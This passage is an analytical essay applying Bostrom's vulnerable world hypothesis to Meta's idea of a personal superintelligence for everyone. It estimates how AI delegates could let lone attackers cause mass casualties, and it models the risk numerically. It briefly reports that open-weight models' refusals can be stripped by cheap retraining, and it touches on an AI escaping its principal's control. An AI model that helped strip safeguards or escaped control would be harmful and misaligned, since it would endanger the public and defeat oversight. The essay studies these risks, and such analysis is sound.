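# The vulnerable world hypothesis applied to universal personal superintelligence

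## Bostrom's hypothesis and the idea of a superintelligence for every person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis in a 2019 article of that name in the journal *Global Policy*. The hypothesis is that once technology reaches a certain level, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless states police individuals, and some global authority restrains states, far more effectively than happens now. Universal personal superintelligence, which the technology company Meta has promoted since 2025, is the idea that every person should have an AI far more capable than any human, working for that person's own ends. The question is whether giving everyone such an AI would create the kind of world Bostrom described, in which a few malicious or careless people can cause a catastrophe, and whether the surveillance and global governance he treats as the general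 remedy would then become unavoidable.

### A bomb from glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since he sees little sign of care or wisdom in technology policy. He adds that nobody can return a ball to the urn, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

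To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and very expensive to produce. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group was known to have ever had one. In his thought experiment, sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass would have been enough to set off a nuclear explosion.

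In this alternative history, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret, but he can't. If he asks colleagues to stop publishing without giving a reason, few will listen, and if he gives the reason, he spreads the knowledge. He persuades Einstein and, through him, President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics outside a few secure facilities. Universities close their physics departments. The unemployed physicists try to guess the secret, some of them succeed, and one of them reveals it. Even if no American revealed it, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

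The authorities try to control the materials. They can hardly ban metal, but they ban glass and seize batteries, though fragments of glass remain everywhere and some people hide what they have. Nihilists, extortionists, revanchists and a few people who want to see what would happen blow up cities. The survivors abandon the cities, and governments raid homes, pay informants and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break into factions that fight each other with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb from the ruins. The danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

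The people in this story are no worse than those of the real twentieth century. Bostrom changes only how hard it is to make a bomb, and disaster follows from the range of motives already present in any large population.

### The definition and its terms

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He uses "technology" in the widest sense, including scientific ideas, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines.

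The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he describes by three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Well-run states have tried for a long time to stop murder, and murders go on.
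2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort. A few people would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual.

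Preventive policing here means stopping a prohibited act before it happens. Ordinary policing relies heavily on the threat of punishment, which does not deter someone who is willing to die.

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would be some 1.2 billion people today. That share is more than double the share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

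Bostrom deliberately sets this bar below extinction, because a catastrophe far short of extinction would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. An argument about AI therefore doesn't have to show that anyone could kill everyone. But it does have to show devastation on a very large scale, since by Bostrom's standards even the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as insignificantly small. It also has to show that this devastation is extremely likely, whereas much writing on AI risk argues only that it is possible.

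### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

A Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create this vulnerability. The world might not qualify if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, because most cities would probably survive. It would qualify if the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

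In Type-2a, "safe first strike", powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which neither side could hide its missiles, so whichever side fired first would come through relatively unscathed. In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many weak actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. His example is a world whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, and which could expect 15 or 20 degrees of warming.

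Type-0, "surprising strangelets", is an accident in which adequately coordinated people who mean no harm go ahead with a technology because they have underestimated its hidden risk. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. American scientists made a misjudgement of this general kind before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. They calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not take part in the reaction.

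Bostrom's article treats machine superintelligence mostly as a Type-2a problem. He describes a race between developers in which the leader must either launch an AI before it is safe or give up the lead to someone more reckless. If everyone had a superintelligence, the danger would instead come from how widely the capability spreads. That makes universal superintelligence a candidate for Type-1, a classification that extends the 2019 argument beyond the cases Bostrom worked through. Universal superintelligence might also be a Type-2b problem if millions of people used their AIs for small private gains at everyone else's expense.

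### How far Bostrom commits himself

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps advancing and the semi-anarchic default condition persists, so its truth would not mean that civilization is doomed. Bostrom uses the term "stabilization" for changing the world order so that a vulnerability does not end in catastrophe.

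Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world. Restricting technological development in general would bring permanent stagnation, which he regards as itself an existential catastrophe, though he favours holding back particularly dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives helps little against a Type-1 vulnerability, because even one person who still wants to cause mass destruction may be enough to do it. The other two ways are extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance, which he thinks would together stabilize most vulnerabilities. He illustrates the policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", a system of compulsory wearable cameras.

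Bostrom gives only qualified support to stronger surveillance and global governance. He says the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto reason" for them, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh, and he leaves the overall balance unsettled. He passes quickly over the costs because he considers them well known, though he mentions that despots could become safe from rebellion and that a world government could fall to a bad ideology with no rival left to show a better way.

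Bostrom argues that civilization needs ubiquitous surveillance to have a general capacity to survive easy-nukes inventions, including unforeseen ones. He accepts that narrower measures, such as vetting the staff of certain laboratories, can give partial protection against particular black balls. Someone worried about one technology can therefore accept his whole analysis and still hope for a fix specific to that technology.

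### What a delegate for everyone would be

On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, set out the company's aim in a short public statement, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the open question was what to direct it towards. He proposed that everyone should have "a personal superintelligence that helps you achieve your goals", which would know its user deeply and work through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the user does. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work while humanity lives "on a dole of its output".

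The liberal argument for giving everyone a superintelligence is that progress has always come from people pursuing their own aspirations, so they should have more power to pursue them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. But the goals he listed were creating things, having adventures and being a better friend, and he did not discuss the small minority of users who would want to hurt people, which is the group Bostrom's argument is about.

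Zuckerberg described what can be called a personal superintelligent delegate, an AI that is far more capable than any human and acts for one person, its principal, in pursuit of that person's goals. Journalists use "superintelligence" loosely, sometimes for any AI whose intellect exceeds human capability. Here it has the stricter sense given by Common Dreams, an AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains.

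Making delegates universal, in the form that puts Bostrom's hypothesis to the test, takes three assumptions.

One assumption is that everyone's delegate is about equally capable, whether the principal is a police chief or a man planning a massacre. The best available help would then reach the apocalyptic residual as well as everyone who would oppose it. Meta's plans already depart from this assumption. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter of August 2026, Zuckerberg proposed free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power, which would give paying users more capable delegates than the rest. Unequal delegates might still be dangerous if the free one is good enough to plan a catastrophe.

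Another is loyalty, meaning that the delegate does what its principal wants rather than what its manufacturer, a government or the AI itself would prefer. A delegate that refused to help with a massacre would be loyal only within limits, and somebody would have to set those limits for several billion people. A delegate that escaped its principal's control altogether would be a different kind of disaster, closer to Type-0, or to Type-2a if competition had pushed its makers to release it too soon.

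The last assumption is that no company or state can disable or overrule everyone's delegates at once. Anyone with that ability could halt an attack in progress, but would also hold much of the central power that Zuckerberg says he wants to avoid. The assumption holds most firmly for open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

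No developer has promised all three. They describe the idea in its purest form, and a government or company might give up any of them if that form turned out to be too dangerous.

### The AI of late 2026

Products on sale are a long way from this. Meta's current offering is Muse, an agent that carries out tasks for its user. In its launch notice, *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, Meta bills Muse as the first such agent "Built for Everyone". By late November, people in the United States and Canada had downloaded it 11 million times, according to The Week's *Muse*. In *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), published on 24 November, Meta calls it "a first step" towards personal superintelligence. Muse books travel, fills in forms, chases refunds and keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything.

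Muse also makes mistakes. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* cites a Reuters report that Meta employees had raised concerns before the British launch. One had received a message from Muse containing random bank balances. A bug that Meta has since fixed apparently caused most of the problems Reuters described.

Muse satisfies none of the three assumptions in full. Most people pay nothing for it, but heavy users in the United States pay up to $100 a month. It runs on virtual computers in the cloud that Meta provides, so Meta could presumably stop the whole service. As for loyalty, a separate "security agent" checks what Muse does against the permissions its user has granted. This guards against an agent that exceeds those permissions, but not against a user who knowingly approves every step of something terrible, which is the case that matters for a Type-1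 vulnerability.

But errands are a poor measure of what the underlying models can do. On 21 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Two days later, *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still examining the proof. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded with a post that begins "Superintelligence is arriving." In the text published in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang says that intelligence is no longer what keeps models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He also finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of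 a system a thousand times more capable than they are, which raises doubt about whether delegates would be loyal at all.

Wang runs a laboratory that builds these systems, and his post is a forecast that rests partly on an unverified proof. Some scientists reject the premise outright. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." But if Wang is right about which gaps remain, they are the practical ones between knowing how to do something and doing it, and such gaps protected the world after 1933. Szilard thought of the chain reaction on a walk, but turning it into a bomb took the Manhattan Project because the materials were so hard to make. A delegate that could only think would leave much of that protection in place, but one that could also run experiments and manage suppliers might not.

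Putting Bostrom's hypothesis together with Meta's idea raises three questions. Would universal delegates make mass destruction easy enough for the apocalyptic residual to cause devastation, as the hypothesis requires? If so, could everyone else's delegates defend well enough to prevent it? And if they couldn't, are ubiquitous surveillance and effective global governance the only remedies left, or would it be enough to give up equal capability, full loyalty or the absence of an off-switch?

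## How a superintelligent delegate could put mass destruction within one person's reach

People who worry about universal delegates may think that a superintelligence is itself a black ball, or that it would invent technologies, including black balls, much faster than people do and give each one to anyone who asked. Bostrom's notion of technology is broad enough to cover both possibilities.

### A black ball, or a faster way of drawing them

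The claim that superintelligence is itself a black ball is usually based on loss of control, meaning that the AI pursues its own ends. Assuming that every delegate is loyal sets that danger aside, but a person might still use a loyal delegate to cause mass destruction. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the debate about rogue AI has distracted people from the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give anyone who used it. He thinks many people who find a machine takeover implausible wrongly conclude that there is nothing else to fear.

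Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, fears a "recipe for ruin", a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He expects science under present institutions to find one eventually, with or without AI, and expects superintelligence to make this happen sooner. He accepts that his real worry is the destructive use of human ingenuity, but superintelligence matters to him because it might quickly find recipes that people would have needed centuries to discover, or would never have discovered.

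Developers also could not build a delegate that knew only harmless science. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons.

A Type-1 vulnerability requires a technology that is both highly destructive and easy to use, and a superintelligent delegate could supply the ease of use. For example, a pathogen that only a large state laboratory could make might become a Type-1 vulnerability if a delegate enabled one person to make it. Neither the pathogen nor the delegate would create the vulnerability alone. The danger therefore depends partly on AI and partly on whether any method of mass destruction that one person could carry out is physically possible. If none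 is, even billions of delegates could not find one.

Mirror bacteria are one candidate. They are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life published a warning and stopped the work. A 2024 report estimated that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that an AI far more capable than today's might create them much sooner. The researchers' restraint helps because so few people can do the work, and it would help much less if anyone could ask a delegate to continue it.

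Some critics doubt that superintelligence would speed up science very much. Science depends on many facts that somebody has to observe, some of them over long periods, so even a large number of superhuman scientists might help little. Nielsen takes this objection seriously. He thinks superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks, partly by using robots to gather data, but that new ones would then appear. Whether the remaining bottlenecks would stop a lone attacker depends on what the attacker lacks.

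### What one person lacks

An otherwise ordinary person who wants to kill on a vast scale needs knowledge, a workable design, practical skill, materials, money, patience and a way to avoid being caught. A delegate would help with some of these much more than with others.

Lack of knowledge has long been an imperfect barrier to building nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, *The Progressive* magazine published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Ted Taylor, whom Nielsen calls the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out their own plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Bostrom regards censorship as a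 stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover what the censor suppresses. A delegate would weaken the knowledge barrier further, because it could make those rediscoveries for anyone.

A superintelligence might help most with design, since it could look for weapons no human has thought of. Even well-informed people are bad at guessing what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But a design is only a prediction until someone tests it. Some of the world's best physicists worked on Castle Bravo, and they badly underestimated its yield. Organisms are less predictable than bombs. A delegate would still have to learn some things by experiment, and a person working alone can't run many.

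The part of the argument about skill has changed most. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would make "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" possible. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he wrote that the new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, and that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Amodei quotes this passage at length but omits the sentence about knowledge alone. He thinks that making a biological weapon still takes enormous expertise, including practical know-how that nobody can get from a search engine. But he fears that an AI could guide an average person through the process over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair. A delegate that worked through glasses, as Zuckerberg proposes,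 could also see the person's mistakes as they happened.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had most of the other things on the list. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them scientifically trained, and it had bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that police found enough sarin nerve gas to kill over four million people. The cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14. Figures like four million exaggerate what any attacker could do, because they assume that every dose reaches a victim, but the gap between the two numbers is still enormous. Perhaps the cult lacked competence, which a delegate could have supplied. Or perhaps spreading a gas through a city is so physically difficult that good advice would have helped only a little.

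Advice helps least with obtaining materials, though this barrier is stronger for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. No amount of intelligence will produce enough plutonium for a nuclear bomb in a flat, but according to Amodei, advances in molecular biology have made the materials for biological weapons much easier to obtain. A delegate might also weaken the barrier by inventing processes that need fewer resources. Bostrom wants governments to discourage research into laser enrichment of uranium because any method that used less energy or a smaller plant would make proliferation easier.

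A person with a superintelligent delegate would need less money than Aum did. Much of Aum's spending went on people and programmes, and the delegate would provide the equivalent of a research staff for the price of a subscription, or for nothing. The person would still have to pay for equipment and premises, though a capable delegate could presumably earn some of that money.

A delegate could also take over much of the tedium. The powerful AI that Amodei describes works on its own for days or weeks, orders materials and directs experiments. But it couldn't keep its user's intention steady. Physical processes would still take time, and someone who is murderously angry may feel differently a few months later.

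A delegate would make a plot easier to keep secret, because one person could do what now takes a team and there would be no accomplices to inform the police. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, worked alone and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Purchases and deliveries would still leave traces. A delegate running on its maker's computers would also leave traces, but an open-weight model on a private machine would leave the maker no record.

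A delegate could therefore supply nearly everything on the list that consists of information. The remaining barriers would be scarce materials, necessary experiments and time, and how long they lasted would depend on how much physical work still required people. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit powerful AI, though he expects it to operate existing laboratory equipment through a computer. Nielsen goes further by including the ability to act in the physical world in his definition of superintelligence, which assumes away much of the barrier that his critics rely on. Readers may disagree about his scenario because they are imagining different machines.

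### Ability and motive in the same person

Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist and a friend of Joy. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy said. He had been thinking of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge.

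Amodei generalizes from this piece of luck. Mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and he suspects that the two are negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill many strangers is less likely to have the discipline for years of training. Exceptions such as Kaczynski and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, became famous partly because they were so unusual.

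The argument is easier to follow as a product:

people who would and could = population × share who want to × share of those who are able

A negative correlation between ability and intent means that the share of able people is smaller among those who want to cause mass destruction than in the population as a whole. Giving everyone a superintelligent delegate would push that smaller share towards one for every kind of weapon where expertise is the main obstacle. A disturbed loner would then have a virologist's competence, so the good character of virologists would no longer protect anyone. The remaining risk would be the number of people who want to cause mass destruction multiplied by their chance of getting past the physical barriers.

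Delegates would also shorten a delay that Bostrom counts on. He expects some black balls to be difficult to use at first, so that for several years only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could do harm. Vetting those specialists would reduce the danger during that time and give governments a chance to prepare more lasting protections. A delegate that could teach anyone the new technique as soon as it appeared might eliminate the delay entirely.

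Amodei thinks the best objection is that a person able to do something terrible may still never do it. Most lone killers are disturbed and erratic. A biological attack is quite likely to infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months, which may be more than most of them can manage. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because loners' motives can change, ideologically motivated terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 will put in a great deal of time and effort, and the wish to kill as many people as possible has to arise only once.

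His reply works better for organized groups than for loners. Bostrom points out that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Such groups had the patience and the motive, and a delegate would give them the competence they lacked. An impulsive loner also lacks patience, which a delegate can only partly supply. The link between ability and motive may therefore break first among small, committed groups, and among lone attackers only if delegates can do most of the physical work too.

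Amodei says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible. He sees "a serious risk of a major attack" across millions of people and a few years, which is a weaker claim than Bostrom's "extremely likely".

### The trade-off between ease and destructiveness

How much a delegate would have to do depends on how destructive the weapon is. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear bomb ("moderately easy nukes") and a doomsday pathogen ("moderately easy bio-doom"), each of which would take five people working for a year to make. But he thinks the pathogen would probably bring civilization down within a few years, because only one group has to succeed, so a delegate would only need to make a weapon that destructive moderately easy to produce.

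Even if nuclear bombs were very easy to make, devastation would require hundreds of attackers, each destroying a city. They would not have to coordinate, so a few fanatics in every country would be enough. But each would have to obtain fissile material separately, and a delegate that had not solved that problem would help none of them. With a sufficiently deadly pathogen, one success anywhere would be enough because the pathogen could spread on its own. Joy observed in 2000 that a bomb goes off only once, whereas an engineered organism can copy itself.

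Biology is also the field that worries Amodei most. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people on that scale, and easier to defend against. So a modest gain in delegates' biological competence, available to everyone, might add a great deal to the danger, while brilliance at mathematics, law and engineering could add little.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation, however, is sixty times the death toll of COVID-19, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell put at 20 million in a conversation recounted in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. Amodei writes of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", so the attack he has in mind could be the worst atrocity in history and still fall far below that threshold.

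Nielsen thinks something much worse is possible. He notes that one strain of the myxoma virus kills nearly all the European rabbits it infects, and he thinks there is a considerable chance that a comparably lethal human virus could exist, though he admits nobody knows. Failing infrastructure and war would add to the deaths. A series of lesser pandemics might also reach the threshold, but delegates would then have to make each release easy enough for many people to manage, so skill and materials would again be barriers.

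### The conditions for a Type-1 case

Universal delegates would create a Type-1 vulnerability only if the physical barriers were weak enough to cross and somebody went through with the attack. Three other conditions are just as important.

For one person to cause mass destruction this way, delegates with the necessary ability must exist and reach the wrong people. Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has doubts about the first condition. Sinha's *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed* reports from an *Indian Express* interview that he sees about a 75 per cent chance that the present push for AI matching humans in every area will fail because of technical limitations. Yet he also thinks a less capable AI could do the damage. The introduction to *TI pioneer*, an interview published by the Estonian broadcaster ERR in November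 2026, paraphrases him as warning that within a year open-weight models could be so capable that releasing them would be comparable to handing out weapons to billions of people. The two statements are compatible, because an AI can be dangerous in biology without surpassing humanity at everything. A failure to build true superintelligence would therefore be less reassuring than it seems.

The delegate must also be willing to help, or its principal must be able to make it willing. But developers can build in refusals. Anthropic trains its models never to help make biological weapons and, according to Amodei, runs a separate filter to catch what the training misses. Russell would go further. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his proposal that an AI should remain uncertain about its goals and, where it lacks information, put humanity's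 interests above its user's. Such a delegate would no longer be fully loyal to its user, which is one way to avoid the argument's conclusion.

Open-weight models weaken that escape, because users can strip out the safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks that refusals are unstable in principle. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear target for a developer, but the boundary between safe and dangerous truths depends on social agreement, and armies, idealists and open-source groups will draw it in different places. Russell concludes that nobody can stop the software from spreading, and would build an unremovable lock into the chips instead. His comparison with weapons describes well how widely the capability could spread, but it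 doesn't show how destructive each weapon would be. Billions of rifles, though terrible, would not be a Type-1 vulnerability unless enough of their owners fired.

Finally, a recipe for ruin must exist, which is the hardest condition to argue about. When Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt, they could name the materials and explain the chain reaction. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody can do the same for a weapon that only a superintelligence could devise, since any route people can already describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. Those who do think of a plausible route have good reason to keep quiet. His own expectation that such recipes exist rests on intuition about how much undiscovered power the physical world contains. He suggests that physicists and chemists tend to share this intuition, while many economists don't.

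An argument that lacks its main evidence deserves some suspicion, and similar forecasts have done badly. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough leading to molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, was "quite likely within the next 20 years". He also believed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had already put new kinds of catastrophic abuse widely within the reach of individuals. Twenty-six years later there are no assemblers, and nobody is known to have committed mass murder with an engineered organism. But Joy did not assume that every individual would have a superintelligent adviser, so his record is stronger evidence against the claim that knowledge is enough than against the claim about delegates.

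Bostrom's standard of "extremely likely" makes these conditions more demanding than they look one at a time. If each of the five had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be about 59 per cent, which is alarming but not near-certainty. In reality the conditions are not independent. A more capable delegate would be better at both finding a recipe and getting round physical barriers, so those conditions would tend to hold or fail together. Among billions of people over decades, even a rare motive would also have many chances to appear. Both considerations raise the figure, but neither shows that a recipe exists.

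Whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin also depends on what protections people have when it is made. Nielsen gives the example of a pathogen that would be deadly to one population but harmless to another that had some immunity. An attacker's neighbours could use their own superintelligent delegates to prepare.

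## How few malicious or careless people are enough

Suppose that a recipe for ruin exists and that everyone has a delegate able to explain it. The number of catastrophes to expect in a year is then a product:

catastrophes a year = population × share willing × share with an unrestricted delegate × chance that an attempt succeeds

An unrestricted delegate is one that will help with anything, and a willing person is one who makes a serious attempt every year. Nobody has measured the last three quantities, but the formula shows how small they would have to be for the world to be safe.

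### From one in a million to eight a year

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a population of 8.2 billion, one in a million is 8,200 people. If each of them has an unrestricted delegate and makes one attempt a year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, there would be about eight catastrophes a year. To keep the yearly risk near 1 per cent, each attempt's chance of success would have to be about 1.2 in a million, some 800 times lower.

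It is pessimistic to assume that each willing person makes an attempt every year. If each tried only once in a 70-year life, there would be about 120 attempts a year. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, there would be a success every eight or nine years on average.

An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so a modest gain in competence at each step greatly raises the chance of success. An attacker with an even chance at each of ten steps succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With a 26 per cent chance at each step, the attacker succeeds about 1.4 times in a million. If a delegate raised the chance to 80 per cent at every step, one attempt in nine would succeed, and 8,200 attackers would cause almost 900 catastrophes a year. But a single step that the delegate can't help with may keep that number low. If the chance of getting the materials stayed at one in 10,000, the same attackers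 would succeed less than once a year on average, even with perfect help on every other step.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a chain of this kind to compare the biological threat from a few powerful actors with the threat from many weak ones. It found that an attacker would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps in the chain, weak actors quickly became the more likely source of an attack. A delegate that carried out several steps by itself would in effect shorten the chain, and the most likely attacker would then be an ordinary individual instead of a government.

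Refusals lower the risk by less than one might expect. If 99 per cent of delegates refused to help and the other 1 per cent were spread at random, 82 people willing to commit mass murder would have an unrestricted delegate. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per year, the yearly risk would be about 8 per cent. But unrestricted delegates would not be spread at random, because people who wanted to commit mass murder would look for them. One person who published an open-weight model without its safeguards could supply all of these people.

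### How much each attack destroys

The formula counts catastrophes of any size, whereas Bostrom's hypothesis is about devastation, such as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. Fifteen per cent of 8.2 billion is 1.23 billion people. If each attack killed a million, it would take over 1,200 attacks to kill that many, or about 150 years at eight a year. The world might reach his economic threshold sooner if people became afraid to travel or gather. If a weapon could kill billions, one successful attack would be enough, and at eight a year the first would probably come within weeks.

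Bostrom argues that because we are uncertain how destructive future technologies will be, making people less murderous would achieve little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom considers it about equally likely that the true figure is a million, 10 million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. This spreads the probability evenly over powers of ten, and there are about 3.9 powers of ten between a million and 8.2 billion. If 100 attackers succeed, each has to kill 12.3 million people to reach the threshold of 1.23 billion deaths, and there is about a 72 per cent chance that the technology is that destructive. If only 50 succeed, each has to kill 24.6 million, and the chance is about 64.5 per cent. Each halving of the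 number of attackers doubles the deaths required from each, which is an increase of 0.3 of a power of ten, so it lowers the chance by 0.3/3.9, or about 7.7 percentage points.

The result depends on a moderate number of attempts succeeding. If all 8,200 people succeeded, each would need to kill only 150,000, and halving their number would not reduce the risk at all. If attempts almost always failed and the yearly risk were 1 per cent, halving the number of willing people would halve the risk. Bostrom was writing about technologies that an average person could use easily. If universal delegates left serious physical barriers in place, psychiatric care and efforts to draw people out of violent movements would reduce the risk far more than his estimate suggests.

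### Sotos's model

A yearly risk of 1 per cent sounds tolerable until one asks how long civilization would last. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked this out while trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. He used two quantities. E is the number of people or other actors who control a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, whether from malice, folly or incompetence. The probability that civilization survives for y years is

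(1 − P)^(E × y)

and the median survival time is approximately 0.7 / (E × P) years. In Sotos's estimate, E is now about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia.

He expects biotechnology to raise that number. To estimate by how much, he searched PubMed for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found that up to 180,000 people had written five or more. If a discovery gave 10,000 people the means to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it each year, the total risk over ten years would be 1 per cent. He also imagines hospitals employing a million people who engineer contagious viruses to treat cancer. To keep the risk to 1 per cent over ten years, each employee's yearly chance of causing disaster would have to be below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

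Universal delegates would push E towards the whole population. With 8,200 attempts a year, each using a weapon that could end civilization, Sotos's approximation gives these results:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes a year | Median time to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 8 years |
| 1.2 in a million | 0.01 | 70 years |
| 1 in 12 million | 0.0007 | 1,000 years |

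So even at the 1 per cent risk, civilization has a 50 per cent chance of lasting one human lifetime. The model is a worst case in some respects, because Sotos assumes that the weapon always works and that its first use ends civilization. His figures therefore don't apply to attacks that kill a million people. He also holds E and P constant, although better defences would lower the chance of success.

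Sotos generalized an earlier model by J. Cooper, who imagined 10 billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that killed half the population. Those inputs imply about a thousand releases in the first year, which would devastate civilization by Bostrom's standard almost immediately. Cooper found that humanity would still last 8,000 years on average, but counted it as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people were left. Most of those years presumably come after the population has become too small to contain many attackers.

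### Who would do it

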